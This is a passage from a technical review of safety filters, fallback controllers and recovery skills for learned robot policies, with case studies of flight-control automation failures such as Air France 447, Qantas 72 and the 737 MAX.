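Sinha and colleagues tested the system on a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 m of a runway's centre line. Its vision network had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and the tests added bad weather. With 100 calibration runs and a risk tolerance of 10%, the aircraft stayed on the runway in all 900 test runs. More than 80% of the runs that triggered the fallback would have failed without it. However, the calibration runs came from the same mix of weather as the tests, so the monitor had been calibrated on the kinds of faults that were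 new to the vision network. The design also cannot return control to the main plan after a fault.

### Filters inside a world model

Equations for the contents of an open bag of sweets are hard to write, so *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) computes the boundary inside a world model. The model compresses camera images into a list of numbers *z*, called the latent state, and predicts how *z* changes after each action. A classifier trained on labelled images supplies the margin *ℓ*(*z*), which is negative once the sweets have spilled. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then approximates the value function and a fallback policy. When the robot runs, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and switches to the fallback policy if the predicted value is too low.

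The value function can detect a failure before it is visible. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one unsafe run, the value function became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Across 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with toppled blocks from 36% to 20%.

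Nakamura and colleagues then had a real arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. They trained one policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned a grip that spills sweets from an open one. This policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter did not needlessly interrupt a good policy. It had no information about the flaw in the demonstrations, so the result supports the claim that a boundary can catch bad actions whatever their cause. But its training data included 150 recordings of spills, so the test did not involve a new kind of failure.

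The researchers also tested new appearances and new dynamics separately, replaying an unsafe motion with the filter switched on. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth, none of which were in its training data. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. With the classic M&Ms, it began to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. The filter had learned how a Skittles bag moves, so its boundary was wrong for the M&M bags.

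### When the world model predicts a false escape

A wrong world model can make a safety filter either too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model of a car on data without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes the opposite error. Its world model was trained without data of a car entering a certain hazard. When the model had to predict such a move, the predicted car vanished from the hazard and reappeared in a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive into the hazard.

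Their remedy, UNISafe, treats uncertain predictions as failures. Several networks predict the next latent state, and their disagreement gives an uncertainty *u*. The calculation subtracts the random variation that each network expects, so that only a lack of knowledge raises the score. Conformal prediction on familiar data sets a threshold *ε*, and the margin becomes

*ℓ̃*(*z*, *u*) = min{ *ℓ*(*z*), *κ*(*ε* − *u*) }

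where *κ* is a scaling constant. The margin is negative if the robot has failed or if the prediction is too uncertain. Running the value recursion on this margin keeps the robot away from states where it could no longer avoid one or the other. The score depends on the transition, meaning the current state and action together, because the predicted state alone can look perfectly familiar, as it did when the car reappeared.

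Seo and colleagues tested the filter in 1,000 simulated runs in which an arm pulled the middle block from a stack of three. They compared it with the earlier latent safety filter and with a version that learned only from successes and treated everything else as a failure.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share overridden by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
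| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the latent safety filter, but it intervened about five times as often, and many of the runs it saved from failure never finished. The results also bear on the dispute about failure data, because a version trained only on successes, which treated novelty as danger, reduced failures, but training that included some failures prevented more.

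In a test on a real arm, the researchers replayed 50 motions that had toppled a Jenga tower, and UNISafe again led to fewer failures than the latent safety filter. However, they assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear while the robot works. This excludes a worn motor or a knocked camera, which a deployed robot is likely to encounter.

### Widening the margin after prediction errors

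Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) showed this with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as it had in training. UNISafe's networks disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal use the observed prediction error instead, which is a residual like those in dynamics monitors. At each step, they measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the new camera image implies:

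*e*(*t*) = ‖*z*(*t*) − *ẑ*(*t*)‖

Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts a threshold as new errors arrive, turns the recent errors into a radius *q*. The filter then judges an action by the worst value within that radius of its predicted result:

*V̄*(*ẑ*) = min *V*(*z*) over all *z* with ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖ ≤ *q*

When the predictions are accurate, the radius stays small and the filter rarely intervenes. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. A cap on the radius excludes implausible states. The radius starts at this cap, so the filter is most cautious before it has collected any errors.

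Cao and Bansal also tested four filters on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In 480 runs, they replayed successful and failed throws under normal conditions, with a sudden jerk, and with camera images delayed by ten frames, or about two-thirds of a second. With delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best competing filter. UNISafe also rescued many of the jerked throws, because its networks' predictions differed for such an unusual action. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

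Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method only reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. Their test was also favourable, because the slippery zone changed the car's speed as soon as the car entered it. Ice, like the wet tiles under a slow walk, may not affect the motion until the vehicle brakes, and by then it may have only 10 m left to stop. Testing the brakes lightly might not reveal the ice sooner, since the vehicle can decelerate at 0.5 m/s² on ice too.

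### Failures inside and outside the boundary

A boundary is most useful against bad decisions. If the model is accurate and the fallback works, the filter can stop a dangerous command whether it came from an unfamiliar image, a gap in the demonstrations or a programming error. Under the same conditions, it can also prevent failures caused by outside forces, as long as those forces stay within the bound that the engineers chose. In both cases, the filter can work even if nobody anticipated the cause.

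Changes to the robot itself are harder to handle. If a quadruped's knee motor drops to 15% of its normal torque, the model overestimates what the fallback can do, so the filter intervenes too late or chooses a movement that the leg can't perform. Faulty measurements can also delay the intervention. If a displaced sensor reads 3 m too far, the vehicle in the braking example switches at a true distance of 10 m and hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s, even on a dry road.

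The filter also protects only against the failures that its margin describes. The margin for the bag of sweets covers only spilling, so an arm could crush the bag without lowering the margin. The arm that fails to wipe up a spill with a green towel never comes near a boundary, because leaving the table wet breaks no safety rule. An engineer could add task failure to the margin, but would then have to define it or collect examples of it.

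For walking robots, even choosing a safe state is difficult, because stopping mid-stride may cause a fall. Which states a quadruped can recover from depends on whether its fallback controller can place the next foot, possibly on the same wet tiles and with the same weak knee as the learned policy.

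## The case for recovery skills over stopping

Some roboticists would put most of the effort into the fallback controller, because a capable one makes the alarm less critical. If a quadruped's monitor raises a timely alarm before half of all falls, and its fallback then keeps it upright in 70% of those cases, the robot avoids only 35% of its falls. But if it can also get up by itself 97% of the time, it ends up stuck on the floor in only about 2% of would-be falls. Without that skill, it would be stuck in 30% of them even with a perfect monitor. A fall is also far easier to detect than an unfamiliar floor, since a tilt sensor is enough. The calculation assumes that the fall breaks nothing and hurts nobody, and that whatever tripped the robot doesn't also prevent it from getting up.

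Proponents add that the usual alternative, stopping, is itself dangerous for many robots.

### Why a balancing robot can't simply stop

*Robot Safety Standards & Functional Safety*, a set of engineering notes, lists three kinds of stop from IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, category 1 halts the machine and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts the machine and leaves the power on. An arm bolted to a bench is normally still and harmless after any of them because its brakes hold it. A standing humanoid falls after a category 0 stop, and also after a category 1 stop unless it first sits down or reaches another pose that needs no power. A category 2 stop keeps it on its feet only if its balance controller works, and that controller may be what failed.

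*Beyond the Collision*, an article in the trade magazine *Machine Design*, warns that when stopping a robot makes it fall, the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. The danger is even clearer for a drone, which hits the ground at roughly 70 km/h about two seconds after its motors lose power at a height of 20 m.

Low, four-legged robots can stop more gently. According to *emergency stop procedures* for Rainbow Robotics' RBQ quadruped, the stop button puts all the joints into high damping, in which they resist movement but accept no commands. The robot may then sink to the floor. Operators should allow up to about 1 m for a safety stop on flat ground, and more on slopes.

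According to a project proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the ISO standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around. ISO is therefore writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers legged and wheeled balancing robots, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public.

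As of June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under review. Its public summary defines which robots the standard covers but sets no requirement for how they should stop. Carole Franklin, director of standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, named falls after a loss of power among the new hazards to address. She expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, describes the aim as defining safety outcomes and letting manufacturers choose the means in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). If that holds, the standard may limit the harm a stop can do without prescribing a procedure, and each manufacturer would have to show that its own fallback is safe.

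### What a fallback can do

| Fallback | Where it suits | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Fixed arms, slow wheeled robots | The robot needs power to balance, or has stopped somewhere dangerous |
| Hold the pose | An arm holding a glass, a humanoid with both feet planted | The fault is in the motors or the balance controller |
| Retreat | An arm backing out of a cluttered shelf, a quadruped leaving wet tiles | Something blocks the way back |
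| Land | Drones | There is a road or a crowd below |
| Protective fall | Humanoids that can no longer regain their balance | Stairs, or a person close by |
| Self-righting | Legged robots that have fallen | A steep slope or a damaged leg |
| Human takeover | Slow tasks, robots that are stuck | The failure develops faster than a person can react |

Human takeover is rarely enough on its own, because the robot has to stay safe while the person works out what is happening. A drone would need to hover first, and a humanoid would need to stand or sit.

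### Getting up after a fall

Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter gave an early demonstration of learned self-righting in *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They trained three networks in simulation for ANYmal, a dog-sized quadruped: one to turn the body upright, one to stand up and one to walk. A fourth network chose among them 50 times a second. In training, each righting attempt began with the simulated robot dropping from half a metre with its joints in random positions.

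The researchers then placed the real robot on the ground in 50 different poses, and disturbed it 50 times while it stood or walked. It fell more than 100 times in total and failed to recover three times. Recovery usually took under five seconds, even with the robot's legs trapped beneath its body.

Choosing which behaviour to run also caused problems. An earlier version with hand-written switching rules sometimes tried to stand at a bad moment and fell again. The learned selector relied on an estimate of the body's height. When Lee and colleagues used the robot's standard estimate, which drifts after a fall, the selector sometimes started the walking network while the robot was lying down. In one case, ANYmal jumped up and hit itself.

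### Catching the robot before it falls

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) paired a learning policy with a recovery policy so that quadrupeds could learn new gaits on real hardware without repeated crashes. The recovery policy takes over when the robot's state enters a trigger set. For Laikago, a 24 kg quadruped, the set includes any state in which the body is below 0.40 m or above 0.55 m, tilts more than 0.26 radians (15°), or moves sideways faster than 0.5 m/s.

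The recovery policy gives control back only when a simplified model of the robot predicts that the learning policy will stay out of the trigger set for the next *w* steps. A longer look-ahead reduced falls in a simulated task in which the robot learned to place its feet close together. During training, the robot fell 551 times with no look-ahead, 335 times with 10 steps (0.16 seconds), and 204 times with 20 steps. However, with 20 steps it used the recovery policy almost twice as often as with none. Averaged over four simulated tasks, the scheme led to 48.6% fewer falls than competing methods.

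A real Unitree A1 did not fall in 45 minutes of learning an efficient gait or in 29 minutes of learning the narrow one, and it fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of balancing on two legs. These results provide little evidence about learned recovery, because the researchers used a model-based controller tuned in simulation, which had worked better on the real robot than the trained recovery network. They also replaced the look-ahead with a one-second takeover.

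Their simulations also provide rare evidence about the handover. The robot fell in 9.5% of training runs while learning to pace (moving both legs on one side together), but in only 2.5% while learning the narrow gait. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the recovery policy's gait, which differs from pacing, so the sudden change made the robot wobble.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, replaced the hand-set limits with a learned value. Their agile policy runs a Go1 between obstacles at up to 3.1 m/s. To predict when it will fail, they define

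*V*(*s*) = max{ *ζ*(*s*), min{ *l*(*s*), *V*(*s*′) } }

where *s*′ is the next state if the agile policy stays in control. The failure score *ζ* is 1 in a collision and −1 otherwise, and *l* is zero or less once the robot is within half a metre of its goal. A value of zero or less therefore means that the agile policy will reach the goal without hitting anything. (Low values are safe here, the reverse of the convention used for recoverable sets above.) A network learned to estimate *V* from 200,000 simulated runs, using the robot's velocity, the position of the goal and the distances to obstacles in 11 directions.

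A score that jumps from −1 to 1 is hard to learn, so He and colleagues raised it gradually over the last ten steps before each collision. The combined system collided in 5.7% of simulated runs with this change and 14.7% without it.

The recovery policy takes over when the estimate reaches −0.05, a little below zero to allow for errors in the network. The controller then searches for a walking speed and turning rate that would bring the robot closest to its goal while keeping the estimate below the threshold, and the recovery policy follows that command. The agile policy resumes once the estimate is low enough.

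| In simulation, with eight obstacles | Agile policy alone | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Collided | 21.7% | 5.7% |
| Ran out of time | 1.0% | 15.2% |
| Average speed of successful runs | 2.39 m/s | 2.08 m/s |

The recovery policy prevented about three quarters of the collisions, but most of those runs ended with the robot stuck among the obstacles. For a robot that shares a corridor with people, getting stuck is still better than colliding. On the real Go1, the system succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs at each of three sites.

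The value predicts whether the agile policy will fail, not whether the recovery policy will succeed. He and colleagues assume that the recovery policy can quickly reach its commanded speed. On a slippery floor it might not, and the switching rule could not detect this beforehand. The network also receives no joint measurements, so a weak knee would affect its estimate only after the knee changed the robot's motion.

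### Falling with less damage

Sometimes no controller can keep the robot upright. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to control such falls on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. A separate predictor detects when a fall has become unavoidable and hands control to the network. The training reward penalizes contact forces, weighted by the cost of damage. A blow to the head or hands counts 1,000 times as much as one to the shins or shoulders, while a blow to the torso, thighs or elbows counts half as much as one to the shins. The reward also penalizes excessive loads on the joints. The robot learned to pull in its legs so that its lower body lands first, to brace with its elbows and to flip its hands out of the way.

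Over more than 5,000 simulated falls, the average peak contact force was 1,279 newtons, 68% less than when the walking policy kept running. Few engineers would leave a walking policy running during a fall, so damping mode, which lets the joints yield slowly, is a more realistic comparison. The average peak force was 59% lower than with damping, and the share of falls in which a protected part hit the ground dropped from 56% to 0.7%.

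On the real robot, peak impulse (force accumulated over 100 milliseconds) was 22% lower than with damping. Impulse and peak force are different quantities, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts the reduction in peak force seen in simulation, but it is the only effect measured on hardware.

The reward covers damage to the robot but has no term for people nearby, so a humanoid that twists to protect its camera could land on someone.

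### Choosing where to go

A retreat or a landing needs a safe destination, and what counts as safe depends on the surroundings. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, for example, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but also hit her, then stopped. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with the US road-safety regulator in November 2023, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over out of traffic. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), according to a review that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote for Cruise and published in January 2024.

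The car had detected a collision, and pulling over is often sensible after one, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another. The manoeuvre did harm because the software chose it after misjudging what had happened. A taxi also stays upright without power, so remaining where it was would have been safer, and Cruise changed its software to keep cars stationary after such collisions. For wheeled vehicles, the accident is evidence against preferring recovery to stopping. For legged robots, it suggests that having more fallbacks creates more chances to pick the wrong one.

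*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORTRESS, a system intended to make that choice depend on the scene. Large models trained on images and text predict what could go wrong and identify places where the robot could safely go. These models are slow, so they run in the background while the robot works normally. When a monitor raises an alarm, a faster planner finds a path to one of those places while avoiding regions that are dangerous because of what they contain. An engineer can write a rule that a drone must never land on a road, but is unlikely to have written one about a roof where people are working or a ladder leaning against a wall.

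FORTRESS classified situations as safe or unsafe more accurately than slower reasoning models queried only when needed, both on artificial test sets and on data from a real ANYmal. It also made planning safer and more successful in simulation and on a real quadrotor. Of the fallbacks described here, it comes closest to handling a hazard that no engineer listed. It still depends on a monitor to trigger it, and the large models can account for a danger only if it is visible and they recognize it. Knowing that a car must not move with a person underneath would have helped the taxi only if its sensors had detected her.

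### The limits of a recovery skill's own training

Critics object that a learned recovery skill is itself a learned policy, limited by its own training conditions, and that the robot relies on it in its most unusual states. ANYmal's self-righting, for example, failed when a joint angle had reached a full turn or more. After one full turn, the leg is physically back where it started, but the network received an angle value that had rarely appeared in training. Once someone has found the problem, one line of arithmetic fixes it.

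The wet tiles with a friction coefficient of 0.2 are a harder case. Lee and colleagues trained with coefficients from 0.8 to 2.0, He and colleagues from 0.4 to 1.1, and Meng and colleagues from 0.3 to 1.0 for the protective fall. The tiles would therefore be outside the training range of all three recovery skills but inside that of the *RMA* walking policy, which was trained down to 0.05. A slippery floor is also a likely reason for needing a recovery skill. The Go1 in *Agile But Safe* did run on icy snow, however. Slopes are a more definite limit. Lee and colleagues expect their controller to fail on steep or rough ground, and Meng and colleagues describe theirs as reliable only on flat or nearly flat terrain, although stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage.

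Engineers can at least train a recovery skill from the states in which it will take over. The recovery policy trained by He and colleagues started at forward speeds of up to 5.5 m/s and with the body tilted by up to 30°. Meng and colleagues collected 81,920 simulated falls of the walking policy, caused by pushes, slips, trips, delays, sensor noise and changed dynamics. Their protective policy started from random poses in the first stage of training and, in the second, from states in those falls that the predictor had flagged. The second stage cut the average peak force from 2,768 to 1,279 newtons. That stage also used a more accurate model of the robot's shape, so the starting states may not explain the whole reduction, but its size supports the critics' concern about skills that engineers test only from convenient positions.

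Such training may carry over to unforeseen causes of falls, because the recovery policy depends more on the robot's pose than on what tipped it over. Some transfer occurred in simulation. When the robot fell under a different walking controller with an unfamiliar gait, the protective policy halved peak contact force compared with damping, although the predictor needed retraining.

This hope is more reasonable after a shove than when the robot has tape round its ankle or a motor at 15% of its torque. The shove is over by the time the recovery policy takes control, but the tape or the weak motor is still there. A familiar starting pose does not help much if the leg no longer responds as it did in training.

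### One policy without a switch

Other roboticists prefer to avoid the handover by training one policy to walk, regain balance and get up. Recovery then doesn't depend on an alarm that could be missed or late, and the robot doesn't suddenly change gait when it is least stable. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) combines human demonstrations with reinforcement learning to train a single policy that prevents falls, softens those it can't prevent and gets the robot up afterwards.

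Lee and colleagues considered using a single policy in 2019 but decided against it. In their experience, robots controlled by networks trained on several tasks at once often slipped and adopted overly cautious postures, and a reward that led to natural motion was harder to find. Separate networks also let them test and repair one behaviour at a time on the real robot. Training methods have improved since then, but training a policy for a wider range of conditions can still make it perform worse in normal ones. When the Go1 policy was trained with motor faults, its speed error on a healthy robot rose sixfold.

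*Agile But Safe* compares a single policy, trained with an explicit constraint on collisions, with a system that switches to a recovery policy. In simulation, the single policy collided in 9.1% of runs at an average speed of 1.41 m/s, while the switching system collided in 5.7% at 2.08 m/s. Adding the learned value and the recovery policy to the constrained policy reduced its collisions to 2.8%, but it reached the goal in 70.5% of runs, down from 77.4%. The comparison tests one constrained training method on one task, as implemented by the proponents of the two-policy system. It covers obstacles in simulation, but not damaged motors or unfamiliar floors.

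The robot could still encounter conditions outside a single policy's training, and it would then have no second controller to take over. Supporters of a single policy can answer that a fallback trained on a narrower range of floors than the walking policy offers little protection in those conditions either.

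## What aircraft flight control shows

Airliners have relied on layers of control since 1988, when the Airbus A320 entered service. Its flight computers limit what the pilot can command, and they switch to simpler modes with fewer limits when they lose the data they need. Investigators have documented the failures of such systems in unusual detail. Airliners use conventional software, so these investigations provide evidence about monitors, limits and fallbacks, but not about learned policies.

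### Airbus control laws

In a fly-by-wire Airbus, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move the control surfaces. Engineers call the rules for this calculation a control law. In normal law, pulling the stick back commands a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight. With the flaps retracted, the computers keep the load factor between −1 and 2.5 g. They also limit pitch, bank and speed.

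Another limit is on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Above a critical angle, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In normal law, the computers keep the angle below this value even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

Flight computers need reliable measurements, which they check by comparison. The A330 has three units that measure airspeed, and its flight computers use the median of the three values. If one value strays too far from the others, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject them as well and drop to alternate law, because they can no longer determine how close the aircraft is to a stall. They also drop to alternate law if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots within a second.

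| Law | What the stick commands | Automatic limits | Typical trigger | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor and rate of roll | Load factor, pitch, bank, speed, angle of attack | None, this is the default | Consistent air data and motion data |
| Alternate | Load factor, and either rate of roll or the roll surfaces directly | Load factor, with the others reduced or lost | Two of three air data units fail or disagree | Mainly motion data |
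| Direct | Positions of the control surfaces | None | All three inertial units fail | Stick position and the aircraft's configuration |
| Mechanical backup | Nothing; the pilot uses the trim wheel and rudder pedals | None | The flight computers fail | None |

The details vary between aircraft models, but each lower law gives up the functions that depend on the missing data. Ice, a blocked tube and a broken wire all lead to the same step down if they make the measured speeds disagree, so the designers didn't have to foresee every cause. Dynamics monitors have the same advantage. The drawback is that each step down gives the pilots more to do when something has already gone wrong.

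Boeing gives the pilot more authority over the limits. As a Boeing 777 approaches one, its computers make the controls harder to move, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can still exceed it. This helps if the computers are wrong or the pilot has a good reason to exceed the limit, such as avoiding a collision. The Airbus design protects better against pilot errors but less well against computer errors. Most safety filters for robots follow the Airbus approach, which is sensible if the filter is more reliable than the policy. But the filter can also be wrong, as it was with the stiffer M&M bags, where it had the wrong model.

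### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 ft (10.7 km) when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. A blocked probe makes an aircraft appear to slow down suddenly. In the investigators' example, the indicated speed drops from 272 to 97 knots although the aircraft is flying as before. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight computers did what their designers intended. They stopped using the airspeed readings, switched off the autopilot and the automatic thrust control, and dropped to a lower control law.

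The captain was resting, and two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night, without reliable airspeed readings. At that altitude, the normal angle of attack was only about 1.5° below the angle that triggers the stall warning. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators' finding of "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

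The stall warning also misled the crew. To prevent false warnings, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. The stalled aircraft fell so steeply that its measured speeds dropped below this limit, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds rose and the warning started again. The flight director, a display of steering cues, had disappeared when the air data was lost. It came back automatically whenever two speeds agreed for about a second, and at times it showed nose-up cues. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists a later change for the A320 that keeps the stall warning active at low speeds.

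Engineers had anticipated the loss of airspeed data and even its cause. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the probes, but not yet on this aircraft. The engineers had not anticipated that a trained crew would fail to recognize a stall for several minutes. The step down to alternate law kept the aircraft controllable, and other crews had survived similar losses of airspeed data. In terms of the rescue formula, the alarm came in time, but the handover and the human fallback failed.

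### Qantas 72

Eight months earlier, the computers of another A330 had made the opposite error by accepting false data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began to send brief false values, or spikes. *In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) traces how the spikes passed the computers' checks.

The computers normally averaged the angles of attack from units 1 and 2. If either differed too much from the other two units, they ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for nearly every pattern of spikes but failed when a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired. The computers then treated the false angle as real and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone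 without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The aircraft carried three units because its designers had anticipated that one might fail. Each unit also had built-in tests for almost every problem its designers could think of. But this unit was probably labelling the value of one quantity as another, so an altitude, for instance, could arrive as an angle of attack. None of the tests checked for this, and the unit sent the spikes as valid data. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations during development had all missed the weakness at 1.2 seconds.

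ATSB found that this was the only time the weakness had caused a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Certification rules allow a failure this serious about once in 10 million hours, so the design met the standard. No robotics team could test a policy for close to that many hours. The crew landed safely 50 minutes after the first pitch-down, and the investigators considered a worse outcome very unlikely. According to ATSB (2011), Airbus redesigned the calculation so that false data from one unit can no longer affect it.

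The two A330 accidents show why engineers can't simply make the check stricter. Rejecting angle-of-attack data at the first spike and dropping to alternate law might have prevented the injuries on the Qantas flight, but it would also remove stall protection more often and leave more crews to fly by hand, as on Air France 447. The redesign avoided this tradeoff because two units still worked. It would not have helped if all three had failed together, as the iced probes nearly did.

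### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's larger engines changed how it handled at high angles of attack, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the measured angle was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings. It could move the tail by up to 2.5° in about ten seconds, and if the pilot countered it with the trim switches, it could start again five seconds later.

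A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had tested an unwanted activation in a simulator, assuming that pilots would quickly recognize and correct it. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticized this assumption because Boeing had not simulated the sensor fault together with the other alarms it would set off. On both flights, the crews had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings while the nose kept dropping.

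Whether a fallback works can depend on the aircraft's state when the crew uses it. A pair of switches that cut power to the tail's trim motor was meant to be the last safeguard. The switches worked on the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the crash, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested using them. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used them too, but by then the tail was badly out of position and the aircraft was flying so fast that the crew could not turn the manual trim wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

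Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. It also limits MCAS to one activation per event and keeps its effect small enough for a pilot to overcome with the control column. These limits help even if the comparison fails, because they bound the effect of a false alarm. They also suggest testing any robot safety filter by asking what it could do if its inputs were wrong.

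### The A320 flight-computer recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320, was cruising in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 ft (30 m), and 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial database of US investigation records. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* describes an uncontrolled movement lasting about four to five seconds, probably during a switch from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another. The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the movement.

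Airbus (2025) concluded that "intense solar radiation" might have corrupted the computer's data. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a chip, turning a 0 into a 1. Belgium's solar research centre considers a cosmic ray more likely, because no solar proton storm was under way that day (SIDC, *Single Event Upset*). The cause has still not been established. The European regulator's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (EASA, 2026) lists a computer malfunction only as a possible contributing factor, and the NTSB is still investigating.

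Engineers have long known about bit flips. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that avionics designers guard against them mainly by having several channels do the same calculation, so that the working channels can outvote a corrupted one. The A380's landing gear software, which he helped write, also kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If a particle changed one copy, the program could restore it from the others.

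A software update, L104, had made the A320 vulnerable. It was meant to improve safety by adding a limit on raising the nose in alternate law and by keeping the flight envelope protections available after some failures that would previously have disabled them. Daniels guesses that these new functions created a new way for the computer to fail because they lacked cross-checks between channels or protected copies of their data.

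The autopilot stayed engaged on this flight, but EASA warns that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. On 28 November 2025, regulators therefore ordered airlines to replace L104, mostly by going back to the previous version. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reported that around 6,000 aircraft were affected and that the software fix would take a few hours at most. Airlines could go back to the previous version because it had a long record in service. If a company retrained its robots' policy every month, the previous version would have a much shorter record.

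### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In these four cases, the automation's trouble began with bad data about the aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014, instead handles situations where the aircraft works but the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere.

Several times a second, the system calculates the path the jet would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. The system takes control only when the path, plus a small margin, is about to touch the terrain. It then flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

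Suppose a jet dives at 45° and 250 m/s. A 5 g pull leaves roughly 4 g to bend the flight path after gravity, so the jet follows a circle with a radius of

*r* = *v*²/4*g* ≈ 1,590 m

and loses *r*(1 − cos 45°), or about 470 m, before it is level. If it needs one second to roll upright first, it loses another 180 m. The system would then act about 650 m above the ground, plus its margin. This is the braking calculation for a vehicle turned on its side, and it has the same weakness. If damage limited the jet to 3 g, the pull-up would take about 930 m, and a system that expected 5 g would start it some 460 m too late.

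Auto GCAS's developers ranked their requirements in a fixed order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid the collision. They put collision avoidance last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept taking control. Auto GCAS therefore waits until later than a pilot would normally pull up, and the pilot can override it. The developers accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes in order to keep false alarms very rare.

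By the early 2020s, the system's developers credited it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the system pulled his jet out of a steep dive. The recovery did not depend on why he wasn't responding. This is good evidence for having a system take over before recovery becomes impossible, when the threat is known and the recovery is reliable. But the engineers built this system for one kind of accident, which they had anticipated. It can't protect against terrain missing from its map, and if its position were wrong, it would compare the flight path with the wrong terrain.

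### Learned controllers under limits

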